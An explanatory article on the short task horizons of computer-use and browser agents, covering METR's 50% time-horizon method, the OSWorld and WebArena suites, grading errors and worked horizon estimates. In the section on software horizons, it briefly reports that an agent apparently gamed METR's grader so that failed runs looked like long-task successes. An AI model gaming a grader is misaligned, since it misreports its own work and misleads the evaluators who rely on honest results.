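# Short task horizons of computer-use and browser agents

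## Computer-use agents and the task horizon

A computer-use agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads the state of a computer and issues clicks, keystrokes or code until it finishes a task. It mostly works through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that people operate with a mouse and keyboard. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that stays inside a web browser. Text agents don't need a screen because they work through a command line, files and code. They are mainly used for software engineering.

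In the spring of 2025, text agents could complete much longer tasks than agents that worked at a screen. The best text agents, such as one built on OpenAI's model o3, finished about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person well over an hour, while screen agents often failed at tasks that take a person two minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated the difference in task length at 40 to 100 times, using OSWorld and WebArena as its main sets of screen tasks, and named poor perception as one cause. Scores on screen tasks have risen steeply since, but the original gap still needs explaining, because both kinds of agent often used the same model, and a model that can find the bug in a molecular dynamics simulation should be able to copy a slide.

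### Two slides, two agents

Suppose somebody asks an agent to duplicate the last two slides of a twelve-slide presentation that is open on a desktop. A person who knows the program needs less than a minute to do this.

The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs the loop and sets its limits. Each step begins with the harness collecting an observation, most often a screenshot of the whole display. It passes the screenshot to the model along with the instruction and a record of the earlier steps. The model then writes out its reasoning, for example that the panel on the left shows slides 1 to 6, so the last two must be further down and the panel needs scrolling. It ends with an action in a fixed format, such as a scroll at the point 140 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top. To complete the step, the harness sends the action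 to the operating system as mouse-wheel input, waits a moment, and takes a new screenshot.

The rest of the job takes perhaps seven more steps. The agent clicks slide 11, holds Shift and clicks slide 12, right-clicks to open a menu, picks "Duplicate Slide", saves, and looks again to check that there are now fourteen slides. Each step is easy, but many small things can go wrong. A click that lands a few pixels off, in the gap between two thumbnails, can drop the selection. If the harness takes its screenshot before the menu has finished opening, the model sees no menu and may right-click again. If the Shift key does not register, the program duplicates one slide instead of two, and the result looks almost right. Programs rarely show an error message for a misplaced click, so the agent has to spot each of these mistakes in a screenshot.

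Some harnesses give the agent text instead of a screenshot, or alongside it. Operating systems let programs publish an accessibility tree, which exists mainly for screen readers, the software that reads a display aloud to blind users. The tree is a nested list of the window's contents that gives each element's role, name, state and usually its position. The menu entry appears there as a line of text identifying it as an enabled menu item named "Duplicate Slide" and giving its coordinates. Web pages have a similar structure called the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of headings, links, buttons and text fields that a browser builds from a page's code. An agent that reads the DOM can refer to a button by its label without working out where it is on the screen.

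These descriptions can be unwieldy or incomplete. The tree for a busy window can run to thousands of lines, and some developers label their buttons badly or not at all. A web application may also draw content such as slides on a canvas, which leaves almost none of it in the DOM. A screenshot still shows what a person would see in all of these cases.

The set of actions an agent may take, called its action interface, also varies between harnesses. It usually includes at least clicks and keystrokes. Some harnesses allow scripts, and some allow several actions in one step, which saves time but means the agent acts two or three times before it looks again.

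A text agent given the same job can write a short Python script instead of using menus. A PowerPoint file is a compressed folder of text files, so the script can open it, copy the last two slides and save the result. The usual Python library has no command for duplicating a slide, so the script has to add blank slides, copy the shapes across and reconnect any pictures. If something breaks, Python prints the line that failed and the reason. The agent fixes the line, reruns the script, counts fourteen slides and stops, after two or three steps in all. The same script would handle two hundred presentations as easily as one.

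The text agent cannot tell whether the copies look right unless it turns them into images. If the presentation is still open with unsaved changes, the script edits an out-of-date file on disk and leaves the user's open version unchanged. The distinction between the two agents is also not sharp, because a computer-use agent whose action interface includes scripts can take the same shortcut. Its success is then little evidence of its skill with a mouse.

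### What the 50% time horizon measures

Software tasks and screen tasks have little in common, so comparing them requires a scale that covers both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's scale, the 50% time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete the tasks at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

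To find the task horizon, METR first times people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asked them to work as quickly as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts, so if one person takes half an hour and another takes two hours, it counts as a one-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

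The original suite had 170 tasks. People take three seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another. In one eight-hour task, they write custom GPU code to make a financial testing tool run thirty times faster.

The agents then attempt each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure; if a task gives a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at roughly human performance. The agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. METR fits a smooth falling curve (a logistic curve) to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

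A two-hour horizon means that an agent can handle tasks as difficult as those that take a person two hours, not that it can run for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go. A browser agent that clicks around for six hours without finishing its task has not shown a horizon of any length.

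Agents also fail some tasks shorter than their horizon and complete some longer ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Greater reliability requires shorter tasks. In the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

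METR counts a task as long only if it is a single coherent piece of work. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. By the same logic, quite a lot of tedious office work is short. Copying three hundred addresses from a spreadsheet into a web form is a one-minute task, even if the whole job takes an afternoon.

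The other convention concerns whose time is measured. METR times professionals who come to each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on some repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a capable person who is new to the work, and someone who uses the same program every day may need only minutes.

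### The software yardstick, 2019 to 2026

The horizon on software tasks has grown exponentially. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By mid-2024, GPT-4o's was still in single-digit minutes, according to AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks*. Kwa and colleagues' paper puts o3, from April 2025, at around 110 minutes. An August 2025 comparison in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists o3 at 92 minutes, Grok 4 at 110 and GPT-5 at 137. About 100 minutes is a reasonable estimate for spring 2025 to compare with the two-minute screen tasks.

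Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a task horizon of about four hours and 49 minutes late in 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.6, followed two and a half months later. AI Newspaper Today reported its horizon as 14.5 hours, while Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, put it at about 12. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March 2026, which probably explains the difference.

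The exact values are too uncertain to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the horizon paper's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. Planned Obsolescence counted 19 software tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the true length could be much shorter or longer than the estimate and still fit the data.

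METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks then in the suite were that long. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In June, it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating. When an agent games the grader, the run looks like a success on a long task, so METR's reviewers have to find such runs and rescore them.

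On 20 November, METR published new measurements that use longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. The new tests also include work that calls for judgment, where the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

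The human timings behind these horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. These errors are small next to a gap of 40 to 100 times.

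The choice of tasks seems to matter much more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolation adds uncertainty, but if these ratios are even roughly right, moving from tidy software tasks to messy ones can shorten a model's horizon about as much as moving to screen-based tasks does under METR's lower estimate. A large gap between two sets of tasks is therefore not by itself evidence that screens cause the difference.

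Time horizons are also hard to compare because equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. The difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

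The screen horizon of 2025, at one to three minutes, was near the bottom of that flat stretch, and the software horizon was well above the top. If screen tasks follow the same pattern, most of the 40-to-100-fold gap lies in a range where extra length makes tasks only slightly harder for an AI, and only a factor of three to seven reflects a real difference in difficulty. A modest improvement could then raise a screen agent's horizon from two minutes to half an hour quite suddenly. However, Fithian's data come from software tasks, and the flat stretch may not exist for agents that have to keep finding and clicking things on a screen for every extra minute of a task.

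## What OSWorld and WebArena test

The task of copying two slides comes from OSWorld, a suite of desktop tasks. Its instruction reads "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." WebArena is a similar suite for websites. METR's estimate of the gap relies on both suites, so any flaw in their tasks, grading or human timings carries over to the estimate.

### OSWorld: chores on a Linux desktop

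In April 2024, Xie, Zhang and colleagues released *OSWORLD*, a set of 369 tasks for a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent about 1,800 hours on the work. They found most of the tasks in help forums, tutorials, how-to sites and video courses, and borrowed 84 from older benchmarks. The tasks use everyday programs: the Chrome browser, Thunderbird for mail, the VLC media player, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and the free office suite LibreOffice. About a quarter of the tasks require more than one program. Thirty are impossible, for example because the program lacks the requested feature, and an agent passes these only by declaring that they can't be done.

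Each OSWorld task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to a saved state. A setup script copies in the files and opens the programs, so the agent often starts in the middle of a job, as it would with a real user. The agent sees a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both. It acts by writing short Python commands that move the mouse and press keys. It can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible. In the original experiments, it had to finish within 15 steps.

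When the agent stops, an OSWorld grading script inspects the computer. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads Chrome's cookie data. If the task was to edit a spreadsheet, it compares the saved file with a correct copy. OSWorld has 134 checking functions, and they generally check only the final result, so an agent that clicks through six menus gets the same mark as one that edits the file directly.

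Most of the tasks are short. The median task needs at least six basic actions, such as clicks, text entries and keyboard commands. In one task of this length, the agent has to fill the background layer of an image open in GIMP with green without touching the object in front. In a much longer one, which needs 104 actions, the agent compares students' multiple-choice exam papers with an answer key and enters detailed marks in a spreadsheet. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the whole suite, about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and only 5% need more than 50.

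### WebArena: copies of four kinds of website

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used their own browsing histories to choose four kinds of site for *WebArena*: an online shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, the software-project site GitLab, and the back office of an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Researchers run all of these on their own machines with sample data from the real sites, which avoids robot checks and sudden redesigns and lets every run start from the same state.

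WebArena has 812 tasks made from 241 templates. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. One template produced both "Fork metaseq", which means copying one software project, and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which means copying every project the company has.

The agent sees the page's address, the open tabs and the page itself, as HTML code, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. It can click, hover, type, scroll, switch tabs or go to an address. It can pick its target by screen coordinates or by a number that the harness attaches to each element, so if the text description contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent can ask to click element 1582. All of the agents in the original paper used text descriptions and element numbers, so none of their failures came from misreading a picture.

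For tasks that ask a question, the grader checks the agent's answer. Some answers must match exactly, others only have to contain the right words, and for those whose wording can vary most, GPT-4 checks whether the meaning is the same. For example, an answer comparing travel times between two places in Pittsburgh must give 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. For tasks that change something, a program checks the site's database or the resulting page. If the task is to ask a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks that it's in the right section and contains the question.

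A typical request is to find when the user last bought shampoo, which means opening past orders until the agent finds one that includes shampoo. In one of the longest tasks, the agent looks up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locates them on the map, works out an efficient route between them, and writes the route into the README of the right GitLab project.

### How long the tasks take people

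OSWorld's human testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not used the programs before. Their median time per task was 111.94 seconds, and they completed 72.36% of the tasks. A significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more, and Epoch AI suspects that people spent much of that time learning programs such as GIMP. METR's professionals were new to the tasks but not to the tools, so OSWorld's times are probably longer than METR's method would give.

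Two studies timed people on WebArena tasks and reported quite different figures. In the original study, five computer science graduate students tried 170 tasks, took 110 seconds on average and succeeded at 78.24%. Half of their failures were slips such as misreading the question or giving a customer's name without the email address. Xie and colleagues later timed people on 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions they used for OSWorld. The median time was 35.38 seconds, and the success rate was 88%.

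The two results are compatible because one is a mean and the other a median, and a few slow tasks raise a mean more than a median. But the choice between them changes the estimated length of a WebArena task by a factor of three, from half a minute to nearly two minutes.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 300 tasks for Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iPhones, Android phones and the web, including 12 that combine a desktop with a phone. Testers averaged 200.97 seconds and 67.54 interaction steps per task. Tasks on macOS took 165 seconds, while those on the other four desktop and phone systems took between 207 and 213 seconds.

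The paper describes this as 1.8 times OSWorld's 112 seconds, but the first figure is a mean and OSWorld's is a median. OSWorld has so many slow tasks that its mean is probably far above 112 seconds. If the mean is about twice the median, tasks in the two suites take people about equally long on average. Either way, tasks in a suite designed to test long workflows take people less than four minutes on average.

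| Suite | Who timed people | Tasks timed | Time per task | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Xie and colleagues | 369 | 112 s (median) | 72% |
| WebArena | Zhou and colleagues | 170 | 110 s (mean) | 78% |
| WebArena | Xie and colleagues | 100 | 35 s (median) | 88% |
| OS-Omni | Shen and colleagues | 300 | 201 s (mean, without web tasks) | 77% |

### Scores from launch to 2026

The best agent at OSWorld's launch, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree without screenshots, completed 12.24% of the tasks. Agents that had only screenshots completed at most 5.80%, which is a fairer baseline for today's leading models because they also work from screenshots alone.

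Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows how quickly such models improved on the revised suite. In July 2025, the best was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in October. By 7 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%. The top entry overall, at 90.2%, was Intelligence Indeed's agent, a framework that can also run code.

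Agents passed the students' OSWorld score of 72.36% in December 2025, when Agent S3 reached 72.6% by trying each task ten times and choosing among the attempts. Single models passed the students' score in April 2026.

Progress on WebArena was slower. The original GPT-4 agent scored 14.41%. When instructed to stop if a task was impossible, it scored only 11.70%, because it gave up on more than half of the tasks that could be done. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* lists later agents at 33.5% (SteP), 58.1% (OpenAI's Operator), 61.7% (CUGA) and 71.6% (OpAgent). The highest, cotomi Act, reached 75.7% in May 2026, still slightly below the graduate students' score.

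These results also depend on a handful of sites that developers have had three years to learn. Agents do much worse on *WebArena-Pro*, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications, where the best result was 37.0%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps. Its tasks also include audio and video, so unfamiliar sites may explain only part of the lower scores.

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. It classes tasks of up to five steps as easy, six to ten as medium, and anything longer as hard. Princeton's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, lists several models from early 2025 with scores between 18% and 28%. GPT-5 reached 42.33% with the SeeAct harness, according to the same group's *SeeAct* page. A year later, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* listed an agent from the company Hark at 97.7%.

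The jump from 42% to 98% in a year overstates how much the models improved. Hark's agent and SeeAct are different systems, and human graders produced Hark's score, although the benchmark also has an automatic grader. The sites also change. Still, scores rose on all three suites, and differences in grading are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

### What OSWorld scores leave out

Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which people type commands. In one of them, the user's word processor has frozen and the agent has to force it to close from the command line. One reviewer sorted all 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample. The total excludes eight tasks that rely on Google Drive, which XLANG Lab's official page, *OSWorld*, lets testers skip.

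In another 30% of tasks, a script can replace much of the clicking. In one, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this with the mouse, but a few lines of Python are enough. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python's spreadsheet tools during a task even though its harness included no separate tool for running code.

Nearly half of the suite requires little use of a graphical interface, so the high scores of 2026 are weaker evidence that agents can click well. The low scores of early 2025 are also more puzzling, because a model that could write scripts could have typed many of its solutions into a terminal window.

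About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the agent has to calculate a value from a table, and the grader accepts only 24.93, though the correct answer seems to be 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires noon pickup and return times, which the user never mentioned. Some errors help the agent. When the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, the grader accepts any smaller zoom level, even one that makes the sheet too small to use.

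If all of these errors made tasks impossible to pass, the maximum score would be about 90%. An agent that scores 90.2% has therefore either solved nearly every solvable task or passed some of the faulty ones, perhaps because the grading was lenient or because someone had repaired the tasks. At this level, a few extra points may depend more on guessing what the grader will accept than on using a computer.

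Many other tasks are merely ambiguous. In one, the agent must align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this instruction was clear. They were surprised by how often working out what the user meant was by far the hardest part of a task. That skill is useful for an assistant, but text agents need it as much as computer-use agents do.

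About 10% of OSWorld's tasks also need live data from the internet. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, and the grader checks for particular elements on TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor changes the layout, no agent can pass that task.

### Why old and new scores don't match

By the summer of 2025, many problems like these had accumulated. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the team behind OSWorld fixed more than 300 of them, which took about ten people two months. Some websites had started to block robots or had changed their pages. Some graders rejected correct work. For example, when the user wanted the first two paragraphs double-spaced, an agent could either change the empty line between them or leave it alone. The new grader accepts both. The original suite also marked changing VS Code's background as impossible,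 although an agent could do it by installing an extension.

The team replaced the old version with OSWorld-Verified. It also began running agents itself on Amazon's cloud, so the results on the official leaderboard come from similar conditions. These changes make scores since July 2025 easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with earlier ones. When a repaired grader accepts work it used to reject, the score rises even though the agent is no better. Many people still call both versions OSWorld. Epoch AI found that the team had changed about another 10% of the instructions since the revision.

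The repairs can't explain most of the progress, because the best screenshot-only score rose from 43.9% to 86.0% on the revised suite alone. But they do weaken the comparison with people, because the human score of 72.36% comes from students who tried the original tasks, before their errors were fixed, using programs they had never used. People would probably score higher on the repaired tasks, especially if they knew the programs.

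Graders also still mark some successful runs as failures. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the agent had done the job and the grader was wrong, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. At the 10.7% rate, an agent with a score of 40% has completed about 46% of its tasks, and one with 85% has completed nearly 87%. The correction is small for the best agents, although faulty tasks probably make up a growing share of their remaining failures. Qian looked only at failures, so the audit doesn't measure how often graders pass bad work.

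Grading only the final result can also hide the steps an agent took to reach it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI judges to check each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can reach the right result while skipping steps a person would take.

Step limits can make a large difference to scores. OSWorld's first agents were allowed 15 steps, but most of the leading entries now have 100. On the Yutori leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50, and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3 went from 9.1% to 23.0%. Weaker models gained much less. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, rose only from 4.4% to 5.0%. More steps would therefore probably not have helped the agents of 2024 much, but the difference between their scores and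 those of 2026 reflects both better models and higher step limits.

Small differences between the top scores mean little, because most entries come from a single run. When Agent S3 ran the suite ten times with GPT-5, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so Claude Fable 5's 2.6-point lead over Claude Opus 5 could be partly luck.

A bigger uncertainty is whether success on Ubuntu carries over to other systems. On Shen and colleagues' suite, Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of the Linux tasks but only 18.8% of the iPhone tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful model overall, completed 85.4% and 41.7%. People completed 74.6% and 75.2% and took about three and a half minutes per task on both systems, so the length of the tasks in human time can't explain why the agents did so much worse on the phone.

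## Turning benchmark scores into a time horizon

METR calculates its time horizons for software from thousands of runs, each recording whether one agent succeeded at one task. The public leaderboards for OSWorld and WebArena usually give only a single percentage for each agent. An agent that scores 40% may have passed the short tasks and failed the long ones, or its failures may have been unrelated to task length.

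METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, introduced a way to estimate a horizon from such a percentage. METR calculated the estimate of 40 to 100 times from existing scores and existing human timings, without running new tests of computer-use agents.

### The formula

METR models an agent's chance of completing a task with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

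Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The slope, β, controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Exam designers use curves of this kind to compare the difficulty of questions with the ability of candidates. METR also assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on the logarithm of the time it takes people.

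Each time the task length doubles, the odds of failure grow by a factor of e^β, where β is the slope. On METR's software tasks the average slope is roughly 0.6, which makes the factor 1.82. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. At a slope of 0.25 the factor is 1.28, and an agent with the same horizon would complete 38% of four-hour tasks. If more than half of the models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to mean much, and drops the benchmark from its main analysis.

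Some benchmarks report separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, which lets METR estimate both h and β by finding the pair of values that makes those results most likely. Other benchmarks report only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns, so METR sets β to 0.6, the software average, and searches for the horizon h that reproduces the score. For each h it tries, METR predicts the chance of success on every task and averages the predictions. It then raises h if the average is below the agent's real score and lowers h if the average is above it. The average always rises with h, so only one value of h matches the score.

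### Human times for the two suites

For OSWorld, METR took the completion times that Xie and colleagues recorded and divided them by 0.7236, the students' success rate, to measure the total human time spent until somebody succeeds. At that rate, a task takes 1.38 attempts on average, so its length grows by 38%.

METR did not apply this correction to its software tasks, where many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise. The correction therefore makes OSWorld tasks look longer relative to software tasks, which narrows the gap slightly.

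Applying one correction to the whole suite is also crude, because the students' success rate varied with task length. They completed 84.91% of the tasks that take less than a minute but only 49.57% of those that take more than three. By METR's reasoning, a task with a five-minute completion time should therefore count as about ten minutes, but dividing by the suite-wide 0.7236 gives about seven.

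The WebArena times come from recordings of people doing the tasks, with no correction for failure. METR's formula also has a term for lucky guesses, which METR sets to zero unless a test has a fixed set of possible answers. Zero is nearly right for OSWorld, although an agent that declared every task impossible would pass the 8% of tasks that are impossible.

### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic simple, the following illustration of the method assumes that every OSWorld task has the same length. METR's own calculation uses the whole spread of task times.

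The median OSWorld task took the students 112 seconds. Dividing by 0.7236 gives about 155 seconds. Suppose an agent scores 41.4%, close to the best results of spring 2025. Its odds of success are 0.414/0.586, or 0.706, and their natural logarithm is −0.347. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives −0.58, so the horizon is 0.58 doublings shorter than the task. That makes it 155 × 2^(−0.58), or about 104 seconds. A software horizon of 100 minutes is 58 times as long.

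Treating every task as the same length changes the horizon little here. In Xie and colleagues' data, about 29% of the tasks took less than a minute, 40% took one to three minutes, and 30% took longer. If typical times in these groups were 35 seconds, 104 seconds and seven minutes, the horizon would be 99 seconds instead of 104.

The assumed slope doesn't matter much either. The horizon is 122 seconds with β at 1 and 59 seconds with β at 0.25, so the software horizon is between 49 and 102 times as long. Any slope METR would accept gives a ratio of roughly this size, because the agent's score is close to 50%, so its horizon must be close to the length of the tasks. The best agents of spring 2025 failed more than half of a set of tasks that mostly take people a couple of minutes, which is enough on its own to show that the gap is large.

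The human timings can affect the estimated horizon more than the slope does. OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena. If a typical task takes 110 seconds, the average reported by Zhou and colleagues, Operator's horizon is about 160 seconds and the software horizon is 37 times as long. If it takes 35 seconds, the median in Xie and colleagues' sample of WebArena tasks, Operator's horizon is 52 seconds and the software horizon is 116 times as long. Switching between these timings moves the gap across METR's whole range.

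### METR's estimates

METR found similar horizons for most of the intellectual work it examined. Horizons for software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Horizons for OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter.

In the text of the analysis, METR also put the difference at about 50 times as of March 2025, and elsewhere at about 100 times for OSWorld compared with coding or mathematics. Part of the variation comes from which horizon the computer-use agent is compared with. If the best computer-use agent has a horizon of 104 seconds, a 50-minute horizon is about 29 times as long and a 200-minute horizon is about 116 times as long. The range of 40 to 100 is best read as the spread of several rough comparisons, since METR did not present it as a confidence interval.

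Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others but were about two years behind them. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take a little under two years at the four-month pace METR had seen in software since 2024. Growth was slower in self-driving. METR measured how long Tesla's software drives before a person has to take over, and that time doubled about every 20 months.

METR appears not to have redone the estimate since. It gave the same range in a January 2026 note. Its page of current measurements still refers readers to the 2025 work for other kinds of task, and none of the updates listed there up to May 2026 concerned computer use.

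### How far METR trusted the method

METR tested the fixed-slope method on its own software tasks, where it could compare the results with horizons fitted to individual runs. The two estimates always agreed to within a factor of two and usually to within 25%. That is a good result, but the software suite is unusually well suited to the test. Its tasks range from one second to 16 hours, so many are shorter and many are longer than most agents' horizons, and the slope the method assumes is the suite's average.

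The method did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so success falls quickly as problems get harder. Given only the overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini, the method estimated a much longer horizon than the full data supported. METR warned that errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

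METR also considered OSWorld one of its least certain cases. It had no breakdown by task, so it could not check whether longer tasks were harder for agents, and it had little else to compare OSWorld with. The first possible follow-up experiment it listed was to collect task-by-task results for OSWorld, WebArena and two other benchmarks.

Leaderboard scores are hard to compare because developers submit agents with different harnesses, so a higher score may reflect better software around the model rather than a better model. Some OSWorld entries also pair a large model with a smaller one, of about seven billion parameters, that locates items on the screen. METR dated these entries by the release of the main model, so the trend doesn't account for the smaller model's contribution. By contrast, METR ran the agents itself on its own software tasks and gave them enough compute that more would not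 have helped.

METR also expects nearly all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and grade, so developers can easily train on similar ones. If this bias is about the same for screen tasks and software tasks, it cancels out of the ratio, but METR had no data showing that it is.

### Why a high score leaves the horizon open

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's paper on a successor suite with much longer tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified by June 2026. The same simplified calculation gives a horizon of about 17 minutes, roughly ten times the 2025 figure, but this time the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

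| Assumption | Horizon at a score of 41.4% | Horizon at a score of 83.5% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.6 | 104 seconds | 17 minutes |
| β = 1 | 122 seconds | 8 minutes |
| β = 0.25 | 59 seconds | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| β = 0.6, a tenth of tasks unsolvable | 129 seconds | 49 minutes |

Going from the steepest slope in the table to the shallowest changes the horizon by a factor of 2 for the lower score and a factor of 29 for the higher score.

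The slope β matters more when a score is further from 50%, because the number of doublings between the task length and the horizon is the logarithm of the odds divided by β. At 41.4%, the logarithm is close to zero, so the result is small whether β is 0.25 or 1. At 83.5%, the logarithm is 1.62, which gives 1.6 doublings if β is 1 and 6.5 if β is 0.25.

Researchers would need many tasks of about 17 minutes to measure a 17-minute horizon directly, and OSWorld has few. They can see only that the agent passes most tasks of about two minutes, and must guess how fast its success rate falls on longer ones. METR has the same problem measuring software horizons above 16 hours.

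Faulty tasks also affect the estimated horizon more at high scores. An agent that scores 83.5% fails 16.5% of the tasks. Epoch AI's estimate of serious errors suggests that, in the worst case, a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass. The agent would then have failed only 6.5% of the suite on tasks that were possible. It would have passed 92.8% of the possible tasks, and its estimated horizon would rise from 17 minutes to 49.

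The effect is larger still for the leading entries on Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% corresponds to a horizon of 21 minutes, or 89 minutes if a tenth of the tasks are unsolvable. The top agent's 90.2% corresponds to 33 minutes, but under the same assumption it has no finite horizon, because the maximum possible score would be 90%. The assumption therefore can't be exactly right, but the scores alone don't determine whether 2% or 9% of the tasks are unsolvable.

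### Which slope is right for screen tasks

The original OSWorld results allow a rough check on the slope. Xie and colleagues reported success rates by task length for one agent, GPT-4V with numbered boxes drawn around the elements on its screenshots. It completed 16.78% of the tasks that take people less than a minute, 13.12% of those that take one to three minutes, and 4.59% of those that take longer. With the typical times assumed earlier, the slope from the shortest group to the longest is about 0.4. At that slope, a score of 83.5% gives a horizon of 43 minutes.

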